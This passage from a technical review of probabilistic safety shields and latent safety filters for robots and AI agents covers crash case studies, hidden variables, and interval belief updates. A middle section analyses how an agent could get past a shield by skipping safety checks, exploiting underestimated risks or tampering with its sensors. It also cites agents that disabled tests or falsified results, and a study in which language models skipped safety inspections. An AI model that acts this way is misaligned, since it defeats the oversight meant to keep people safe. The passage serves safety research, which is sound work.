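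Adding uncertainty did not reliably make the robot safer. When its predictions were already underconfident, making its position estimates underconfident too halved the stated risk and lowered the success rate from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, the effect that can hide satellite collisions. That is plausible, since the stated risk fell while the robot sped up. But they changed the confidence in the position by altering the localisation filter's noise settings, which can also make the position estimates less accurate.

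### Two crashes

In two self-driving car crashes, safety functions acted on wrong estimates, according to official investigations. Neither car is known to have used a formal belief-space shield, so we can't infer from these crashes how often such shields fail. In both cases, though, the sensors had detected the person, and the software then made a wrong inference.

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at 44 mph. She was then roughly 100 metres ahead. The car could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding its software's braking limits.

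The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the class changed, it ignored her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road. It instead predicted her path from the usual goal of the new class, such as a bicycle continuing along its lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. The software kept tracking her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

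The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of a crash. It relied on the human operator, who had been looking down while a television show streamed on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also criticised Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

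The other crash happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car braked hard but still hit her. The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. Its response to side collisions was to pull over out of traffic, so after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged her forward.

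The engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes and found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the woman (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Fox Business, in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, lists three errors that led the car to move on: errors in the woman's location, in which part of the car had hit her, and in the car's own location. She was injured but survived.

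Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure. A shield also needs a fallback for when it blocks every action, and that fallback can cause harm if the software chooses it using the same wrong state estimate.

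## What if the belief leaves out the variable that matters?

A designer who writes down a POMDP has to list its states, and can at least check that list for omissions. For tasks such as melting wax or pouring rice, the states and their transition probabilities are hard to write down, so engineers instead train a neural network on recorded images and actions. This network, called a world model, learns its own summary of the situation and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. The summary can leave out a quantity that matters for safety even though no one chose to omit it.

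### Filters on a learned state

A latent safety filter checks actions against this learned summary. As Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnySafe*, it has these parts:

- An encoder turns camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state.
- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state $z'$ after an action $a$.
- A failure classifier, trained on labelled examples, gives each latent state a safety margin $g(z)$, which is negative if the state counts as a failure.
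- A safety value $V(z)$ estimates the smallest margin that will occur if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on.

The value $V$ follows the same recursion as in BeliefSF, but without the human opponent, and the filter uses it in the same way to allow or replace a proposed action. Reinforcement learning estimates $V$ from futures the world model generates.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the latent state of Dreamer, a widely used world model, as a representation of a belief state. The latent state has a random part and a memory that carries information forward. It resembles a belief because it summarises past observations and actions, and each new image updates it.

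A Kalman filter that tracks a pan's temperature without measuring it still has an entry for temperature, and the variance of that entry grows, so a belief barrier would keep a wider margin. Dreamer, by contrast, learns mainly by reconstructing its camera images. If temperature leaves no mark on the images, training does little to make Dreamer represent it, and no variance grows. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calls the first case a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown. An unknown unknown violates the premise that the list of states contains everything that determines whether an action fails.

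### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

Kim and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax from going above 72°C. They trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded lifts. The failure labels for both came from the infrared camera, so even the colour-only filter learned from accurate labels. The filters then supervised a controller that simply left the pan on the hotplate.

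The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 of 20. On average, the colour-only filter intervened well below the temperature limit, so it had not simply missed the danger, but its fallback action usually left the pan where it was. In one test, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would cause a failure, but lifting it actually kept the wax safe.

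In a simulated version, a vehicle starts in a hot area and must leave before it overheats, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it has left. The colour-only filter therefore learned to stop inside the hot area, where the vehicle overheats without ever looking burnt. With infrared, the filter learned to accelerate out.

In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. The filter used the world model to predict the next 16 steps and took the highest failure probability over those steps. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake only once.

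The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings, so a belief that tracked its contents would start with about a 50% chance that it was full. A tilt that would empty any full bottle should then get a spill probability of about 50%. Values below 20% suggest that the colour-only model was overconfident, in addition to having no information about the bottle's contents.

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of gap:

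- In an estimation gap, the observations are not enough to tell whether the system is violating the safety constraint now. The wax task has this gap, because colour images reveal little about temperature.
- In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot reliably foresee it. The rice task has this gap, because a spill is visible but the contents of the bottle are not.

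Hidden variables can also change how often failures occur without changing the camera images. If nearly every bottle in a new kitchen is full, the same tilt will cause more spills than it did in training. *Safety Certificate Against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* warns that such shifts can invalidate safety certificates learned from data, even when the mechanics stay the same.

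### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$, which is "safe" or "unsafe". They divide this reduction, the mutual information $I(Y;X)$, by the original uncertainty:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the label is before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it determines the label.

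The remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, so the researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output. They then use the probe's average prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, in place of $H(Y \mid X)$. This error cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower bound. A low score can therefore also mean that the probe or the encoder missed something in the image. These are the results for the wax task:

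| Observation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Infrared | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Plain accuracy makes the colour camera look nearly as good as the infrared one because most test cases were safe. The published figures imply that at least 87% were, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would have been right about as often as the colour probe, but with zero normalised information. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, also reveals the problem. The exact values are uncertain because the wax test used only about four recordings.

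In the rice task, the colour camera scored 0.96 on normalised information, because a spill is visible once it has happened. Finding a gap in prediction requires a different test. Kim and colleagues gave each world model a short history, had it predict 16 steps without new observations, and compared the predicted failures with the real ones. The two rice models had almost the same overall score, so a designer who looked only at that score would have missed the gap. On the few cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right 75% of the time and the colour-only model 25%.

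### Two remedies and their cost

To address the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues trained a world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too, so the robot needs the infrared camera only during training. When the filter used this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The colour images still contained no more information about temperature, and the normalised information stayed low, at 0.15. The filter had learned what to do but not exactly when. On the infrared camera's brightness scale, where 0.75 marks the limit, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

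To account for the prediction gap, the researchers changed the threshold rather than the world model. They recorded the failure probability each model assigned to 50 action sequences that caused spills, then used conformal prediction to choose a threshold that should let through at most 12% of such sequences. The colour-only filter had to block any sequence with a predicted failure probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 24%.

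| Filter | Pours allowed, full bottle | Pours allowed, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for full bottles, but the colour-only filter also blocked 82% of harmless pours. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as expected, since it cannot distinguish them. Lowering its threshold reduces spills only by also blocking more pours from empty bottles.

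The 12% target limits the share of spills that the filter misses, not the share of allowed pours that spill. Each filter had 50 trials with each kind of bottle. The colour-only filter allowed 16 pours, and 7 of them (44%) spilled rice. The filter with touch allowed 37 pours, and 7 of them (19%) spilled rice.

### How much caution a latent state forces on a filter

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to estimate this conservatism from recorded data. The method sorts the recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken in similar latent states. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one dangerous action.

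To block every dangerous action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must block every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions there. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can block.

An experiment tested this in a simulated maze where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changed between episodes and was visible only in the camera images. The experiment compared three places where safety labels can enter the training, with each filter calibrated to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions.

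| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The finished world model had discarded information about the block, even though the block appeared in its images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never both allowed the safe action and refused the dangerous one. The filter still met the 2% limit because most of the dangerous actions involved walls. A designer who checked only the overall rate would have missed that the filter allowed 15% of the actions the block made dangerous.

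With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but 6% of episodes ended against a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters. The encoder reads the same images as the world model, so it can recover information the world model discarded, such as where the block is, but not information the images never contained, such as the temperature of wax that looks the same hot or cold.

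Overlap depends on the size of the cells, and a trained classifier can do better by separating actions within a cell. A filter's caution evidently also depends on how the latent state arranges information, not only on what information is lost. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the full state, including the block's exact position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder.

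### Can a model notice what it has never observed?

A filter could also become more cautious when the world model is unsure. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with theirs. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

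Their score separates ignorance from randomness by taking the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one network predicts a 100% chance that the rice will spill and another predicts 0%. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so the score is 1 bit. If both networks instead predict a 50% chance of a spill, the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0.

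A hidden variable tends to produce the second case. After enough recordings of full and empty bottles, the networks should all predict an uncertain outcome, and the score subtracts that uncertainty. Seo and colleagues subtract it deliberately, because filters that counted all the uncertainty were often too cautious. The version that used total variance failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

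Disagreement can also be low when the predictions are wrong. Berger and colleagues found that the long-range predictions of Dreamer-style models tend to drift towards situations that were common in training. The networks agree about those situations, so the disagreement score falls while the error grows. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone absent from the training data, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as the model expected. The disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle.

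Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. If the prediction errors grow, their filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This kept the car from crashing. In tests with delayed camera images, where a robot arm threw a tomato into a bin, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next-best method. But it can react only after an error appears in the latent state, and its statistical guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents.

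A hidden variable whose effects are visible in training can also widen the range of predicted outcomes. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula, where the outcome depends on an unseen film of oil. The paper's filter plans for the worst outcome that is plausible under the model. In tests on a real robot arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

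None of these signals helps if the variable does not affect the latent state. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system in which a hidden quantity grows without limit and makes the system less and less safe, while the latent state stays constant. The world model predicts the latent state perfectly. A safe run and an unsafe run produce identical latent states and actions, so no monitor that uses only those can tell the runs apart.

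Their more familiar example is a cart that balances a pole on a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds in the first and off the other end after 9 seconds in the second.

If the hidden variable instead settles into a limited range, a filter can use a fixed margin that covers its worst value. But the designer has to know that range, which usually means measuring the variable at least during testing.

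## Can an agent get past the filter by exploiting its beliefs?

The cart whose filter no longer had an accurate estimate of its position ran off the track by accident. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has an incentive to reach situations where the filter is wrong, because an action the filter passes by mistake earns as much reward as any other. The agent can skip a check that might reveal a danger, search for a plan whose risk the filter underestimates, or change what the sensors report.

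### Skipping the check

Suppose an action has an 8% risk of failure under the current belief and the limit is 10%, so the agent may act. It could first run a free check. In 30% of cases the check would raise the risk to 20%, and in the other 70% it would lower the risk to about 2.9%. If the belief is correct, these risks must average out to the original one:

$$0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.7 \times 0.029 \approx 0.08$$

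An agent that checks may act in only 70% of cases, but it fails in 2% of all cases instead of 8%. Many designers would welcome that trade. But if the agent earns 1 for acting and nothing otherwise, it does better by not checking, because checking lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.7.

This seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that this result holds because a decision-maker can always ignore what it learns. The paper proves that free information can harm an agent that has to act on it, if the agent judges options by their worst case over a set of probability distributions. A filter similarly keeps the agent from ignoring bad news, because it updates the belief with every reading and enforces the limit on the updated belief.

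Blau described the problem in 1974, in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*. In his chance-constrained example, sample information has negative value, and perfect information is even worse. The same can happen here. Perfect information would tell the agent whether the action will fail, so it would act in 92% of cases and lose 0.08. With a weak check that raised the risk to 20% in only 5% of cases, it would lose 0.05.

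Charnes and Cooper, whose 1959 work is a standard source for chance constraints, replied to Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, objecting that he had only hinted at his wider claims about Bayesian and classical statistics. But *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) calls chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

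In 1985, Jagannathan tried to remove the anomaly by adding a utility function that penalizes failure. LaValle replied in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming"* that this creates a different problem, so Blau's example still holds. Nau re-examined the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987), using one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint. LaValle's point seems right. The negative value comes from the limit itself, so a designer who wants to eliminate that negative value has to change the rule.

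So far, the evidence that belief-based shields give agents an incentive to avoid information is only theoretical. The tests of ConstrainedZero, the belief barriers and BeliefSF did not measure whether agents avoided information. The closest experiment used language models without a shield. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four models to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing.

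In 50 scenarios where inspection was free and had no consequences, all four models always inspected. Tafveez then added a duty to fix any problem found, which could delay or cancel the launch. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still always inspected, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspected 90% of the time and o3 only 40%. When he kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, the rates for Sonnet and o3 rose to 96% and 86%. The threat to the launch therefore affected o3 much more than the duty did.

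In an exception to this pattern, adding the duty and the threat of cancellation raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 55% when inspecting meant losing 60 points. Tafveez suggests that such wording may make inspection look like a required procedure. The scenarios also stated the option to inspect, so they do not test whether a model would notice by itself that a check was missing.

### Rules under which looking pays

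One solution is to penalize the agent for failures. If the penalty for a failure is $c$, acting unchecked is worth $1 - 0.08c$ and checking first is worth $0.7 - 0.02c$. The two are equal at $c = 5$, which is also the penalty at which the agent would be indifferent about acting at a 20% risk. Below that penalty, the agent would want to act even after a bad check result, but the filter would stop it, so it prefers not to check. At a penalty of 10, acting unchecked is worth 0.2 and checking first is worth 0.5.

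The incentive disappears if the agent would decline every action that the filter would block after the check. But this requires the designer to set a penalty for failure, and the right penalty depends on the reward. If acting earns 3 instead of 1, a penalty of 10 is no longer enough to make the agent check.

A limit that applies only at the start of the run also removes the incentive not to check. The agent can check and then act whatever the result, since its total risk is still 8%. The same kind of limit let the rover of Ho and colleagues enter a tunnel it believed was probably rocky. Their recursive constraints forbid this, so the agent again has a reason not to check. In the stripped-down cave, the rover earns 10 under those constraints. If it could switch off its sensor, an option Ho and colleagues did not give it, its belief in "rocky" would stay at 0.5, the expected cost of tunnel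 A would stay exactly at the limit, and the rover could go through and earn 12.

With a support shield, an accurate reading can only remove states from the set of possible states (the support), so looking never makes the shield forbid an action it would otherwise allow, and may make it allow more. Carr and colleagues point out that in the Evade task the agent can scan its surroundings to shrink the support.

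*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds this property into shields for systems with unknown physical quantities. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point, but its response to commands is uncertain. The shield assumes the weakest braking that its current bounds allow, and measurements tighten those bounds. Feng and colleagues require that tightening a bound never reclassify a safe state as unsafe.

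A probability of failure cannot behave this way, because a check that lowers it in some cases must raise it in others. The train's shield avoids this by starting from the worst case, which makes it more cautious at first. Its bounds still have a small chance of being wrong because the measurements are noisy.

A designer who wants to keep a probabilistic limit at every belief can have the shield run the check itself, or block the action until the agent has checked. In the example, either option gives the 2% failure rate whatever the agent prefers. Both work only for checks the designer knows about.

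### Searching for underestimated risks

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, of which 200 are dangerous. The filter passes all the safe plans and misjudges each dangerous one as safe with a probability of 1%. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

On average, two dangerous plans pass the filter along with the 800 safe ones. An agent choosing among them at random would pick a dangerous plan about 0.25% of the time. But if the dangerous plans are shortcuts that earn more reward, an agent that takes the highest-reward plan picks a dangerous one 87% of the time. If all the errors had the same cause, the figure would be 1%, because the filter would misclassify either all 200 dangerous plans or none.

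An agent can carry out such a search without explicitly comparing plans. In reinforcement learning under a shield, it tries many actions over many episodes, and training strengthens the ones that the shield allowed and that earned high reward.

This is a form of the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006. When a decision-maker picks the option with the best estimate, that estimate tends to be too optimistic, as *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply this to choosing among plans, such as maintenance schedules, that must stay within a budget. The plans that pass tend to be ones whose cost the estimate understates, just as the actions that pass a shield tend to be ones whose risk it understates.

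Kim and Jang also calculate a margin that covers the selection. Suppose a program compares $G$ plans, has $n$ independent cost samples for each, and admits a plan if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its samples exceed the budget. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every admitted plan then has a true probability of exceeding the budget of at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G/\eta)}{2n}}$$

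In a digital-health trial with 349 participants and 17 candidate plans, a limit of 20% gives a guaranteed ceiling of about 30% at 95% confidence. A thousand times as many plans would raise the ceiling only to about 34%, because the margin between the limit and the ceiling grows with the logarithm of the number of plans. Keeping that margin to one percentage point for 200 plans would take about 45,000 samples of each plan.

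The formula requires a finite list of plans, and the samples must come from the true cost distribution. If a filter draws its samples from a wrong belief model, the margin accounts for sampling error but not for the model's errors.

When the belief is correct, selection does no harm. Suppose the corridor robot, whose detector is right 95% of the time, keeps looking until its belief that a corridor is blocked falls from 0.5 to at most 0.1. It enters as soon as "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" readings by one, so it will eventually enter every clear corridor and 1 in 19 of the blocked ones. If clear and blocked corridors are equally common, 5% of those it enters are blocked, which matches its belief on entering. A filter that used only the latest reading would eventually let the robot into every corridor.

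*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy freely, exploitability is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Applied to failure rates, this means that a wrong model will usually rate some policy as safer than another when it is riskier.

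The theorem does not establish how much riskier that policy is, or whether training would find it. It covers finite models with visible states, so it does not apply directly to beliefs. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

Experiments have found this problem in learned safety estimates. Many constrained reinforcement learning methods train a cost critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action, and compare its prediction with a budget. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in predicted rewards are harmless if the ranking of actions stays the same, but predicted costs have to be right in absolute terms because they are compared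 with a fixed budget.

The proposed repairs all raise the estimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* trains several critics and uses an upper confidence bound on the cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* stores unsafe states from earlier in training and adds a cost for returning to similar ones. Each repair can also rule out safe actions.

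Seo and colleagues trained the world model for a latent safety filter on limited data that did not show the robot entering a certain failure region. When an imagined run entered the region, the model predicted that the robot would jump out of it to a safe place. The filter's safety value is calculated as if the robot takes the best available action at every step, so training on the imagined escape led the filter to rate dangerous situations as safe. Cao and Bansal warn that comparing the safety value with its training target may not reveal such an error, because both come from the same wrong model.

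Selection can therefore mislead a filter that relies on a learned summary of past observations. In that experiment, though, the filter's own safety policy exploited the error, not the supervised agent. So far, only theory and the results with cost critics support the claim that an agent can learn to find plans whose risk an explicit Bayesian shield underestimates.

### Changing what the sensors report

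Suppose the corridor robot can tape a picture of an empty corridor over its detector, so that every reading is "clear". If the belief model includes the tape, a "clear" reading is equally likely whether or not the corridor is blocked, and the belief in "blocked" stays at 0.5. If the model treats the readings as ordinary, two of them lower the belief to about 0.003. The shield then lets the robot enter, although half of these corridors are blocked.

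*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for a person and an AI assistant who share a goal but have different observations. If the person knows the assistant's policy, they can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they see. Interference leaves them more uncertain, but not systematically wrong. A person who "observes naively" instead takes every observation at face value, as does a shield whose model omits the tape.

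The agent's policy matters to the shield's belief when the agent has information the shield lacks. Suppose the robot has a second camera and applies the tape only when that camera shows a crate. The tape is then proof that the corridor is blocked. A shield that models how the tape affects the readings, but not when the robot uses it, would still put the probability of a blocked corridor at 0.5.

An agent can also benefit from interference when the belief is correct. In the earlier example, an agent with an 8% risk and a 10% limit would gain from covering the sensor before it ran the check.

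Theorists have long expected agents to tamper with their own inputs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts Ring and Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. If the reward is part of the observation, the box can always supply the maximum reward of 1. They calculate that an agent that would earn 0.8 on average without the box will choose the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists. They argue that an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward would not consistently make this choice.

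*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes calculating the reward from the agent's history or belief instead of from its latest observation. An agent then gains nothing by faking a picture of diamonds if the belief accounts for the faking. A belief-based shield has the same protection, but both methods are vulnerable if the model leaves out the means of tampering.

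Agents that run code have already tampered with their checks. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents disabled tests, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate results. The paper warns that such changes persist and build up over later rounds when an agent can rewrite the software around it. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets to test whether a detector can tell real success from an AI system's manipulation of several measurements at once. They concluded that the detection methods left considerable room for improvement.

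None of those systems used a belief-based shield. In the nearest demonstration, from BeliefSF, a simulated human learned to keep the car's belief close to uniform, but that human was an opponent, not the agent the filter supervised. The theory implies that the supervised agent will tamper whenever the model omits a way to tamper and doing so increases its reward.

### Deception or ordinary reward-seeking?

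A robot that tapes over its detector may have worked out what the shield believes and used the tape to make that belief false. Training may also have reinforced the taping, without the robot modeling the shield at all, because robots that did it got through more corridors. The number of collisions could be the same in both cases.

*REALab* (2020) describes a simulated environment for studying tampering. It acknowledges that it has no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. It recommends measuring both the corruption and the agent's true performance, and comparing them with a baseline agent's. This comparison can show that a design encourages tampering, but not whether the agent has any representation of the shield's belief.

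Other researchers define deception by its effects. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies AI systems trained on ratings from people who see only part of what happens. It compares a policy that gets the best possible ratings but does not perform best with one that performs best but does not get the best ratings. The paper proves that, compared with the second policy, the first must make people overestimate its performance more, give up real performance so that people underestimate it less, or both. It calls the first behavior "deceptive inflation" and defines it without mentioning intent.

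Stated reasons are weak evidence of intent. When the models in Tafveez's experiment explained why they had skipped an inspection, a classifier labelled at least 99% of the explanations as weighing expected costs and benefits, and none as deliberately avoiding knowledge. But the labelling rules gave the cost-benefit label precedence whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. Tafveez also found that the models often did not mention wording changes that had altered their decisions.

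Interference also doesn't prove that an agent has bad aims. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes hide an observation to communicate something more important that only it knows.

The distinction matters when a designer tries to fix the problem. If the robot tapes over its detector only because doing so increases its reward, adding the tape to the belief model removes that incentive. But a robot that can reason about the shield's belief might look for another trick that the model omits.

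## Can a shield guard against a whole set of possible beliefs?

A designer who estimates a detector's error rate from a limited number of images will get it slightly wrong, and the error carries over to every belief computed from that rate. Scarbro and Mangal therefore replace the single rate with a range. Their shield tracks all the beliefs that rates in the range could produce and allows an action only if it is safe enough under the worst of them. They call the underlying model an interval POMDP.

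### From labelled images to intervals

Suppose the corridor robot's designer tests the detector on 100 images of blocked corridors, and it wrongly reports "clear" for 5 of them. Scarbro and Mangal would use this count to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that is valid at any sample size. At 95% confidence, the interval for the rate of false "clear" readings runs from 1.6% to 11.3%.

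If the detector does equally well on 100 images of clear corridors, the belief in "blocked" after one "clear" reading could range from 0.016 to 0.113. With a 10% limit, a single-belief shield computes 0.05 and lets the robot enter, but a shield that uses the whole range keeps it out because 0.113 is over the limit. A second "clear" reading would lower the top of the range to 0.016. If the designer instead tested the detector on 1,000 images of each kind and found the same share of errors, the range after one reading would be about 0.037 to 0.065.

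The shield needs an interval for every pair of state and label, and the guarantee requires all of them to contain the true rates. The chance that at least one interval misses is no more than the sum of the individual chances. TaxiNet, the simulated taxiing aircraft, has 16 states and 16 labels, which makes 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in the whole table, each interval can have an error probability of only about 0.02%, so the intervals must be wide. If each had a 5% error probability, the sum would be 12.8, and the bound would guarantee nothing. Scarbro and Mangal use a significance level of 0.05 in their experiments, which supports 95% confidence in the guarantee only if that level applies to the whole table.

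They argue that the intervals also make the shield more robust to new conditions. That protection is limited, because collecting more data narrows a confidence interval but doesn't reduce the effect of a change in lighting. If dim light lowers the detector's accuracy to 80%, the rate of false "clear" readings is 20%, which is outside even the interval from 100 images. A designer who wants to cover such changes has to widen the intervals by judgement.

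### Updating a set of beliefs

After each action and label, the exact new set contains the result of Bayes' rule for every belief in the old set and every permitted combination of rates. This set can have an awkward, non-convex shape, and the number of corner cases grows exponentially with time. The shield therefore stores a simpler set that contains it, made up of a lowest and a highest probability for each state. The update has four steps:

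1. **Predict.** The transition probabilities are known exactly, so the predicted probability of each state is a weighted sum of the old ones.
2. **Weight.** Bayes' rule multiplies each predicted probability by the rate at which that state produces the label. Both factors are now unknown. The program replaces their product with four linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies, although some impossible values satisfy them too.
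3. **Normalise.** Bayes' rule then divides by the total. A change of variables published by Charnes and Cooper in 1962 makes this ratio linear.
4. **Bound.** The program finds the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. Each search is a linear program, which means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

Each approximation can only enlarge the set, so no belief that the intervals permit drops out.

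To judge an action $a$, the method starts from an ordinary shield $\Omega$ for visible states. Under a belief $b$, the probability that $\Omega$ would allow the action is

$$\phi_a(b) = \sum_{s\,:\,a \in \Omega(s)} b(s)$$

The new shield admits the action if the lowest value of $\phi_a$ over the whole set is at least a threshold $\beta$.

Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that do not change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the perception system returns a label that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief is 0.4 and the rates favour state 2 as much as possible:

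$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538$$

The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.871$$

If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks it. A single-belief shield that used the middle of each range would compute a probability of 0.727 for state 1 and allow the action. If the same label came up again, the probability of state 1 would be between 0.671 and 0.968, and both shields would allow the action.

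### Constant or changing error rates

Suppose the second label is the other one. The single belief drops to 0.43, close to where it started. The set widens to between 0.127 and 0.771, so the shield's belief is less precise after two labels than it was before the first.

Part of this widening comes from letting the rates change between labels. The lowest value, 0.127, requires state 1 to produce the first label with probability 0.7 at one step and 0.9 at the next. If the rates are unknown but constant, the correct range is only 0.20 to 0.66.

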